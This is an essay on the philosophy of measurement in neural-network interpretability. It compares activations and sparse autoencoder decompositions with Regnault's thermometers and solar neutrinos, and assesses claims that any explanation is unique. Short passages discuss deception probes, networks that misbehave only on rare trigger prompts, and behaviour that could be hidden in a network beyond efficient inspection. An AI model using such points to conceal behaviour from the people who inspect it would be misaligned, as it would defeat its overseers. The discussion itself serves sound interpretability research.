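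Regnault's test worked even with imperfect tools. His apparatus included thin tubes of air whose temperature he measured with mercury thermometers, a type he later rejected. The tubes held so little air that an error in measuring their temperature made little difference to the final readings, and his test was whether those readings agreed.

But specimens that agree may all be wrong. Suppose every air thermometer showed X²/100 when the true temperature was X. They would all be correct at 0 and 100 but show 25 when the true temperature was 50, and they would still pass Regnault's test. The test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it cannot show that a type is accurate. It also may not single out one type, as the NYU notes point out, because two types might pass but disagree with each other, or none might pass. Regnault saw a hint of this problem when a thermometer filled with a sulphur-containing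 gas read about 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer showing 321°C.

Better evidence came later, when William Thomson defined an absolute scale of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes, according to the nineteenth-century paper *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which scientists use their existing standards to build better ones, which then correct the old. For example, people first trusted simple heat-measuring devices because the readings roughly matched the feeling of hot and cold. The devices then showed that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel colder in summer.

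Chang and van Fraassen conclude that scientists can make their theories and instruments fit together better, but cannot step outside them to compare a reading with the true value. Isaac accepts their history but disputes their conclusion. He points to Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin measured it from the jittering of small particles in a liquid, Robert Millikan from the charge on oil drops, and others from the blue of the sky. These methods rely on different theoretical assumptions yet give nearly the same number. Isaac takes this as evidence of a stable feature of the world, even if the theories about that feature later change.

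Isaac's other sign of success is precision, which he defines as getting the same value on repeated measurement. This is hard to achieve with a physical instrument. A network gives the same activation every time, so repeating a run doesn't support an interpretation. Regnault's test is useful only when researchers apply it to interpretations, such as by checking whether repeated runs of one method find the same features.

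### Observing the centre of the Sun

More can go wrong when an instrument is far from the object it measures than when it touches it, as a thermometer does. In 1982 the philosopher Dudley Shapere considered an extreme case, the centre of the Sun, which nobody can see. He argued that physicists directly observe the Sun's interior when they detect neutrinos, particles that are released by fusion there and pass through almost anything. Raymond Davis, the chemist who first detected neutrinos from the Sun, wrote that they take two seconds to reach its surface and about eight minutes more to reach the Earth.

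They need a good deal of theory to do so. *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation* (Pessoa, 2019) describes the parts of this theory using Shapere's example. A theory of the source explains how the Sun makes neutrinos. Four protons combine into a helium nucleus and release two neutrinos, so the number of neutrinos depends on the rate of fusion. A theory of transmission covers what happens to the neutrinos on the way to the detector. A theory of the receptor explains how the detector responds, which in Davis's experiment meant how a neutrino turns a chlorine atom into an argon atom.

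Detectors found far fewer neutrinos than physicists had predicted, and the mistake could have been in any of the three theories. It was in the theory of transmission, which didn't account for neutrinos changing from one type to another as they travel. The early detectors could register only one type. Falkenburg (2025), in *The Causal Structure of Neutrino Observations*, finds it ironic that Shapere chose this example without knowing that neutrinos change type. According to SpaceRef's *Earthbound experiment confirms theory accounting for sun’s scarcity of neutrinos*, the KamLAND experiment later observed the effect in neutrinos from nuclear power plants, so physicists no longer had to make assumptions about the source.

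In a neural network, the theories of transmission and of the receptor are trivial, because recording an activation only means copying a number. Researchers also know the arithmetic that produced the activation, but they have no theory of the source with which to predict the activations a network will produce when it recognises French or intends to mislead someone. Solar physicists had such a theory for the sun, and could calculate how many neutrinos a given rate of fusion would release.

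The receptor is trivial only if nothing after the recorded number counts as part of the instrument. A researcher who includes a probe or a sparse autoencoder in the instrument also needs a theory of how that tool works, because it is a trained program and may have learned to respond to the wrong thing.

### Reading a concept or an intention

A probe for French has much the same problem as the thermometer. X is how strongly the network treats a passage as French, Y is the activation vector, and f is the rule the probe has learned. Passages entirely in French and entirely in English serve as the fixed points. Two probes could separate these passages perfectly and still disagree about an English recipe full of French words, one scoring it 0.50 and the other 0.26, just as the mercury and water thermometers disagreed. Labelling the recipe more carefully would not show which probe is right, because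 the label would describe the text, not how the network treats it.

Even the fixed points are hard to find when measuring an intention, because a network may give a false answer either to mislead the user or because it lacks the right information. A researcher can tell a network to lie and train a probe on the resulting activations, but using that probe to detect deception nobody asked for means applying it well beyond the cases used to calibrate it. Regnault's mercury thermometers show the risk. They all agreed at 100°C and were within 0.6 degrees of one another at about 150°C, but at 350°C the two he compared differed by 6.5 degrees.

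Psychologists have a similar problem measuring anxiety and intelligence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even if a questionnaire gives repeatable scores that fit a statistical model well, this does not determine what it measures. Joel Michell argues that psychologists have assumed such attributes are quantities without seriously testing this. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that the statistical models do provide a test, since a model that treats an attribute as a quantity may fail to fit people's answers.

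Another doubt is whether some concepts belong on a single scale. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt raise this doubt about loose concepts that vary with context, such as poverty, and deception may well be another such concept. A network might handle outright lies, misleading omissions and flattery quite differently. If so, it would have no single level of deception for a probe to measure. Two probes could then disagree without either being faulty, and Regnault's test would not apply, because it assumes a single value.

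### What remains of the reversal

The historical claim is right about some instruments and wrong about others. Biologists studying the dense bodies in blood platelets first had to establish that the dots were real. With thermometers, getting a reading was easier than interpreting it. Some solar neutrinos changed type on the way to the detector, and physicists could not have recognised that any were missing without a theory of what the Sun should produce. Interpreting a clear reading was therefore difficult long before neural networks.

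Even so, people who stress this history have to concede to Ayonrinde and Jaburi that reading a network's activations differs from measuring temperature. Regnault had to worry about the glass and the connecting tubes, but nothing comparable comes between an activation and its recorded value. He also knew roughly what he was trying to measure, because people could feel hot and cold long before they had thermometers. Interpretability researchers have no such starting point for most activations, so they have to propose the quantity X as well as the law that connects it to the readings. They therefore face only one part of Regnault's problem, but in a harder form.

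Thermometry is still a better model for this work than traditional microscopy. Once a biologist has ruled out artefacts, a picture of a thread is good evidence of a thread, but an activation of 3.7 doesn't resemble French, just as a column of mercury doesn't resemble heat. Some modern microscopy also records data that don't resemble the object. In ptychography, which *Experience Generalized* also describes, a computer has to reconstruct the object from images that are an uninformative blur.

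The comparison with thermometry can also make the prospects for interpreting neural networks look too good. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity that obeys simple laws, and Thomson needed those laws to define a scale to check Regnault's thermometers against. Tal doubts that the same gradual process can standardise measures of well-being. Thermometry may be a fair guide to what researchers can achieve with a concept such as French, which has clear examples and clear counterexamples. An intention is more like the attributes that psychologists study, and psychologists have yet to agree that those attributes are quantities.

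## The view that no single decomposition is the right one

Regnault could test thermometers against one another because he assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. Some interpretability researchers doubt that a neural network similarly has only one right explanation. They accept that the readings are exact, but think several incompatible explanations may fit them equally well. If so, the reasons for trusting a reading will not help anyone choose between those explanations.

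A small piece of arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a researcher reads the activation (3, 1). There are at least three ways to split it into parts:

3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1)

2(1, 0) + 1(1, 1)

2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1)

All three use two parts and add up to exactly (3, 1), but they lead to different interpretations. If (1, 0) stands for French and (0, 1) for cookery, the text is very French and slightly about cookery. But if (1, 1) is itself a feature, perhaps for French recipes, the network may not represent cookery separately. The choice also affects experiments, because a researcher who ablates the part with the larger coefficient will be left with (0, 1), (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the decomposition.

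A sparse autoencoder chooses between decompositions through its training objective, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the objective in a general form. For the original type of sparse autoencoder, leaving out an extra term that some versions add, it is

‖h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

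As before, h is the activation, the d's are dictionary directions and the z's are their coefficients, which cannot be negative here. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

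The three decompositions of (3, 1) all reconstruct it exactly, so only the penalty can distinguish them. The arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are about 1.41 long, so scaling them to length 1 multiplies their coefficients by about 1.41.

| Decomposition | Coefficients for directions of length 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 2(1, 0) + 1(1, 1) | 2 and 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1) | 2.83 and 1.41 | 4.24 |

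The penalty selects 2(1, 0) + 1(1, 1), but nothing in the reading favours that decomposition, and a different rule could select another. TopK, a popular newer type of sparse autoencoder, usually has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. If that number were two, all three decompositions would score equally on its objective. If the dictionary had a direction along (3, 1), the penalty would select it over all three, because its single coefficient would be 3.16, the length of the arrow.

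### When many readings settle the question

Choosing between decompositions is hardest with only one activation. A sparse autoencoder trains on millions or billions of activations and has to use the same dictionary for all of them, which can rule out nearly every alternative.

Suppose that activations have three dimensions, and that each one combines two of three directions, a, b and c. The activations that combine a and b lie in one plane, those that combine b and c lie in another, and those that combine a and c lie in a third. Given enough activations, a researcher can find the three planes without knowing any of the directions. The a–b and b–c planes intersect along direction b, and the other two intersections give a and c. No other set of three directions could account for all the activations using two at a time. But if a and b only ever appeared together, the researcher could find the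 plane containing them but couldn't identify the two directions within it.

Mathematicians have proved many uniqueness results of this kind. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of this work assumes a particular process generated the data. The results then give conditions for recovering the true parts. With a neural network, part of the dispute is whether the activations are sums of a few fixed parts.

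Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid assuming a true dictionary. They ask instead when two sparse autoencoders, trained separately on the same kind of data, are bound to agree. They prove that the two will nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of their directions, if the reconstruction error is low, the readings are varied enough, the directions occur in enough different combinations, and directions that occur together are sufficiently distinct. The last condition has the form

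(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where z is a code, meaning a list of coefficients, Dz is the activation it produces, and δ is a small number. In words, a code and its activation must have roughly the same length. If two different codes produced the same activation, their difference would be a code of some length that produced an activation of zero, which the condition forbids.

The example of (3, 1) breaks this condition. With all four directions in the dictionary, subtracting 2(1, 0) + 1(1, 1) from 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) leaves 1(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) − 1(1, 1), which is zero. So the activation has several codes even though the dictionary is fixed. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well but mark different directions as active. Two research teams could therefore agree on the complete list of features and still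 disagree about which ones a given sentence contains.

They also tried to build sparse autoencoders that meet the conditions. On artificial data made from a known dictionary of 4,096 directions, the sets of active directions in two runs of a standard TopK model overlapped by only 11 per cent. A redesigned model raised this to 99.7 per cent. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overlap was 40 per cent for the standard model and 38 per cent for the redesigned one. A simpler change, allowing negative coefficients, gave the highest overlap, at 63 per cent. The redesigned model had the lowest reconstruction error, so more accurate reconstruction did not make the runs agree more. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure fails to find the best solution. But we would also expect these results if real activations are not sums of a few fixed directions.

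### Different seeds, different features

A simple test of whether sparse autoencoders find the features of a network is to train two on the same activations and compare them, much as Regnault compared thermometers of one type. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this test on one MLP of Pythia-160M. The two autoencoders had 32,768 directions each and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

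A sparse autoencoder's directions come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Each dictionary entry has one vector that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the reconstruction. They counted an entry as shared if the algorithm matched both vectors to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, so even shared entries could differ noticeably.

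Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries on the language model Pythia and found that they shared only 42 per cent of their entries. Larger dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

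Some of these orphans were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 on new text. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to stray characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the network uses.

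How much dictionaries disagree depends on the method. Sparse autoencoders trained with the penalty on the sum of coefficients agreed more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of that type, with smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90 per cent of directions were shared. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Orphans do not prove that the dictionaries conflict, because each dictionary can correctly identify things the other misses. Supporting the sceptical view requires cases in which two dictionaries divide up the same thing differently.

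Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no feature breaks down into others. To test completeness, they took dictionaries of different sizes for the language model GPT-2 Small and added directions from a larger one to a smaller one. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had left something out. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary of 768 had nothing like it.

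Using a bigger dictionary creates a different problem because of the penalty. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six directions, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary has room for nine, one for each coloured shape. If blue and square are arrows of length 1 at right angles, the penalty is 2 for describing them separately and 1.41 for using a single "blue square" direction. The penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

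To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It approximated each one as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right original out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so the Einstein direction may contain information that its parts leave out. These results cast doubt on whether the larger dictionary is atomic, but they don't show that the smaller one is. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise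 choosing the size of dictionary that suits the task.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search extensively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Engineers can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. One design checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and outputs 1 if either holds. It seems reasonable to ask which design the network had learned.

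Interpretability researchers usually approach such a question in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. One is to find a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what its neurons do. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with the activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

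Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it might be running. They change the neurons there and check whether the output changes as it would if they had changed the matching step of the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle, but the effect levelled off after about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation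 because it has one more node than its rival.

An explanation of XOR has to account for only four combinations of inputs, apart from some noise added in training, so unsurprisingly many explanations succeed. An explanation of how a language model completes sentences would have to fit far more cases. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who expects this should explain why.

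### Matching a network to any algorithm

The theory behind the method of starting with an algorithm is called causal abstraction. It holds that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two always have matching effects. Suppose the task is to complete the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for this has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and it outputs the other person's name. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead of "Juana". The researcher then looks for a part of the network's activation that can play the same role, patches it in from the other sentence, and checks whether the network's answer also changes to "Kristi". The interchange intervention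 accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's output.

The part does not have to be a single neuron. Researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible transformation that gives the activation new coordinates, and then swap some of those coordinates. Most use maps that only rotate the activation, so they in effect assume that variables correspond to directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and some variables may not correspond to directions.

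Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can; that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer; that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it; that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order; and that the network performs the task correctly. Roughly speaking, if every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. It can then move the network to an activation that gives the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with computation that the map did.

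In experiments on completing sentences like the one about the mango, Sutter and colleagues got nearly perfect accuracy with a flexible map at every stage of a language model's training, even before the model could do the task. Rotations came close to perfect only once training was complete. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In a simpler task, one algorithm scored only about 50 per cent even with the flexible maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still not being flexible enough.

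Restricting the maps to rotations or other linear transformations requires assuming that networks represent things as directions, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead. Its example is a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with an added neuron that records the gender of the subject. The neuron is connected to nothing afterwards, so the model's behaviour cannot depend on it.

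Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The model also has a direction for grammatical number, which is −1 for both phrases because both are singular, and it writes "are" whenever this value is above zero. The activations are therefore (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Now suppose a map treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable. Replacing the man's value of this variable with the woman's moves the activation by (3, 3), from (−3, −1) to (0, 2). The number value is now above zero, so the model writes "The man are". A researcher might conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, but the map has combined gender and number, which the model keeps separate.

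Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in models trained on a grammatical agreement task and a two-digit addition task. Even a correct match can leave questions open. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a network and an algorithm is not unique, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under intervention does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

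### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

These failures have more than one cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes underspecified explanations from overdetermined ones. An explanation is underspecified when the evidence is too weak to decide between candidates, as when many different probes predict the same labels equally well. This problem mainly affects methods that predict or reconstruct, including sparse autoencoders. Methods that intervene are mainly affected by overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

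The paper's minimal example of overdetermination is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting all the nodes outside it to zero. The last two columns of the table show what happens when the researcher forces one node to 1 while the input is 0. Forcing a node cannot change the output of a circuit that leaves it out.

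| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the circuits match the network's output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits makes the choice worse, because it eliminates the circuit with both nodes and leaves a tie between the one with only A and the one with only B, which play identical roles in the network. Forcing the nodes one at a time singles out the circuit that contains both.

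The two problems therefore need different remedies. Researchers can reduce underspecification by limiting the explanations they consider, for example by requiring simpler probes. They can reduce overdetermination by testing the network more rigorously, usually through more targeted interventions. If at least one candidate explanation predicts every result correctly, further tests can only shorten the list of explanations that do.

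This weakens the sceptical view. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may have survived only because the test for a circuit was so weak. But it doesn't refute the view, because the example works only when someone knows which interventions will distinguish the candidates. In a large network, a backup mechanism may operate only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the search for the right interventions as an open problem.

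### The argument that the true explanation is unique

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network contains one true explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. This is an ideal account of how the network's learned internal structure produces its behaviour on a given range of inputs. They defend this belief with a version of the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous as a defence of science. Relativity, for example, helps satellite navigation work. This success would be a miracle if relativity were completely wrong, so it is more reasonable to believe that relativity is at least approximately true.

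Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this reasoning twice. They first apply it to the network itself. A well-trained network makes accurate predictions about cases it wasn't trained on, which would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to anything in the world. They conclude that the network must contain a real explanation for researchers to find. They then apply the reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If that explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the activations represent something, it would be another miracle if the researcher's explanation were nothing like the real one.

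They then conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique, but no step of the argument separately establishes uniqueness. The no-miracles argument is that truth explains a theory's success better than luck does, which gives no reason to prefer that theory to another that is equally successful. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities.

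Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that their standard is stricter than the one in the XOR experiments, where a circuit only has to give the right final output. They want an explanation to match the network layer by layer, and many of the 85 circuits might fail that test. But all three decompositions of (3, 1) would pass, because they reproduce the activation exactly. A complete record of every calculation would also pass, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation because it isn't concise.

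The argument therefore succeeds only if exactly one of the explanations that match the network at every layer is also the best by some agreed standard, such as brevity. This condition matters because the argument's proponents hold that all of a network's properties depend on its numbers. If so, and two explanations agree with those numbers under every possible intervention and are equally concise, it is hard to see what could make only one of them true. A physicist, by contrast, can suppose that two theories with the same predictions differ over something nobody has observed.

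### Patterns that compress the data

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a standard of this kind in *Real Patterns* (1991). An image can always be described dot by dot, but that description is long. If there is a shorter one, such as "ten black squares, with a few wrong dots at these places", then on Dennett's view the image contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Random dots have no shorter description and so contain no pattern. This answers the objection that researchers merely invent features, because whether data can be compressed doesn't depend on what a researcher wants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but they point out that a zip file is compressed and explains nothing.

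A sparse dictionary can pass Dennett's test easily. The Pythia activations that Nelson and colleagues studied have 768 numbers each, so writing one out at 16 bits per number takes 12,288 bits. Their sparse autoencoders describe it with 40 coefficients and the positions of the 40 active directions in a dictionary of 4,096, which takes 40 × (16 + 12) = 1,120 bits. This description is inexact, but it is about an eleventh as long. The dictionary must also be stored, but its size is negligible when spread over many millions of activations.

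But a dictionary trained from another seed has the same format and takes up the same space. If it reconstructs the activations about equally well, both are real patterns by Dennett's test. Dennett accepted this. He thought two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each useful for prediction, with no further fact to decide between them.

Choosing the shortest description instead of any short one may not help much. The data in the three planes formed by the directions a, b and c could also be described with six directions, two chosen arbitrarily within each plane. Every activation would still need a label for its plane and two coefficients, so the description would be longer by only three directions, or nine numbers, however many million activations there were. The description using a, b and c is shorter, but by so little that a slightly different notation could reverse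 the result. Dennett's reply thus shows that a decomposition can be more than an invention. It would show that one decomposition is right only if the best one were shorter than its rivals by a margin that doesn't depend on the notation. Researchers would also need to compress the network's responses to interventions, because activations can contain a regular pattern that the network never uses.

### More than one level

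Pluralists think it is a mistake to ask for a single right decomposition. A chemist and an engineer can describe the same battery in different terms and both be right, because they are interested in different things. Similarly, one researcher may want a direction for Einstein and another directions for scientists and for Germany. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this, although they believe in a unique ur-explanation. They say the best explanation for a particular person depends on the concepts that person already has and on how much precision they need for their purpose. Guaranteeing that a system is safe, for example, takes more detail than steering it roughly.

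Even if no single decomposition is the right one, some can still be better than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They can choose these criteria freely, but once they have chosen, how well an explanation meets them is objective. If several explanations do equally well, the researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to produce.

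This reply works only if the competing explanations answer different questions or one can be translated into the other. It can reconcile a coarse dictionary with a fine one when each coarse feature corresponds to a definite group of fine ones. The XOR results are harder to reconcile because Méloux and colleagues held the question and the level of description fixed. In one explanation, a neuron may compute "at least one input is 1", while in another it computes a different logic gate. These are not two levels of description, so pluralists would have to show that the explanations differ only in notation or find an intervention that distinguishes them.

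## Whether exact reading ends the problem of detection

The views described so far differ on interpretation, but on all of them, anyone with a network's weights can read whatever it computes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what individual neurons in language models respond to, gives a strong version of this claim, describing "full observability" and precision limited only by the computer's arithmetic. If that is right, there may be nothing left to detect.

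### How exact a reading is

Recording an activation involves no sensor, so the recorded value contains no sensor noise. Copying the value also leaves it unchanged, whereas a biologist alters a cell by staining it.

The same input does not always produce the same activations. Computers round numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because rounding the first sum loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

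Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines measured the consequences in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable next token. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

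Thinking Machines traced the differences mainly to batching, although many people had blamed the processor's many cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. Another user's request can therefore change the last digits of an activation, and if two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change the answer. When He and colleagues used code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The code was slower. In a test on a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 answers rose from 26 seconds to 42.

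Each recorded number is still exactly what the computer calculated on that run. But an input produces the same activation at a given place in the network every time only if the researcher also fixes the batch size, the code and the hardware. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "perfectly reproducible" experiments depend on this condition. Rounding differences hardly matter for large effects, but if patching an activation flips a close choice between two tokens, the researcher should check that rounding alone doesn't flip it.

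Fast code also leaves some numbers out. The usual programs for attention process text in blocks and never store the full table of how much each token draws on every other. To read that table, a researcher has to run slower code, which may round differently. People without the weights have no readings. These exceptions are minor for someone who has the weights and controls the machine.

### Inputs that nobody has run

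A more serious limit is that an activation exists only once someone has run the network on an input. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different prompts of 20 tokens. A computer running a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁹. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run.

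Researchers can only read a network on a sample of prompts, and the sample may not include the ones that cause misbehaviour. If a network misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a random sample of a million prompts has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example. If it misbehaves only when the prompt opens with three particular tokens, only about one random prompt in 125 trillion will reveal the problem. A researcher could read every prompt in the sample exactly and still miss it.

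Interpretations drawn from a sample have the same weakness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes an earlier finding that one standard method produced markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

The weights partly remove the need for sampling, because they determine the network's response to every input, including those nobody has run. For example, the ReLU neuron described earlier has weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of zero. If its first input is between 3.9 and 4.1 and its second is between 0.9 and 1.1, its output must be between 0.85 and 1.15. We can calculate this range, which holds for infinitely many inputs, without running the neuron on any of them.

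Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this kind of reasoning to circuits. They join a network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. A verification program then searches for any input, within a small distance of a chosen picture, that makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. If the program proves that none exists, the circuit matches the network to within that amount throughout the region. The method found circuits with this guarantee in several standard image networks, whereas circuits that researchers had selected by testing sample inputs stopped matching after tiny changes to the picture. But the guarantee covers only inputs close to the chosen pictures, and bounds of this kind tend to loosen with every layer. Covering all the prompts that a large language model might receive would be much harder.

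### Searches that full access does not make easy

Some facts about a network are hard to find even for a single input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, suppose that a researcher has every weight of a multi-layer perceptron and ask how much computing various searches would take. In one search, the researcher chooses an input and looks for a circuit, up to a chosen size, that by itself gives the same output as the whole network on that input. Checking any one candidate is easy, because the researcher only has to run it, but a network of just 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons.

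Adolfi and colleagues prove that this search is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve many well-known problems for which no fast method is known. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is harder still, because even checking one candidate means considering every input. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

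Adolfi and colleagues suggest that researchers find circuits in practice because a weaker goal is easy to reach. Suppose a researcher lists 1,000 neurons and keeps only the first k. Keeping all of them gives the right output and keeping none does not, so at some point dropping one more neuron must break the circuit. The researcher can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit works and needs at least one of its neurons, but it may also include hundreds that contribute nothing.

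Removing neurons until every one left is indispensable can also mislead. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three nodes whose values are x₂, x₁ and x₁, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the nodes are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the output always equals x₂. Removing any one node gives wrong answers, which makes all three look necessary, even though the x₂ node would be enough by itself.

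These complexity results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have some structure that makes the searches easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. Theoretical work in cryptography also suggests that, under standard assumptions, someone could hide behaviour in certain networks so well that no efficient inspection would reveal it, even with the weights. This supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that full access doesn't bring understanding. It also means that researchers may be unable to detect something in a network even when numbers they already have completely determine it.

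### Features that appear by chance

Researchers can also report something that isn't there. The claim that a network has a feature for French may be a false positive even if every number behind it is exact. The readings contain no noise, but the texts are a sample, and a feature may be more active on the French ones by chance.

Suppose a researcher tests 100,000 features for a link with some property, and none has a real link. Chance produces a departure of at least three standard deviations 0.27 per cent of the time, so about 270 features will pass that threshold. About 6 will pass a threshold of four, so four is also too low for 100,000 features. At five, the expected number of false positives falls to about 0.06. The researcher also has to count every layer, dictionary and property they tried, including those left out of the published paper.

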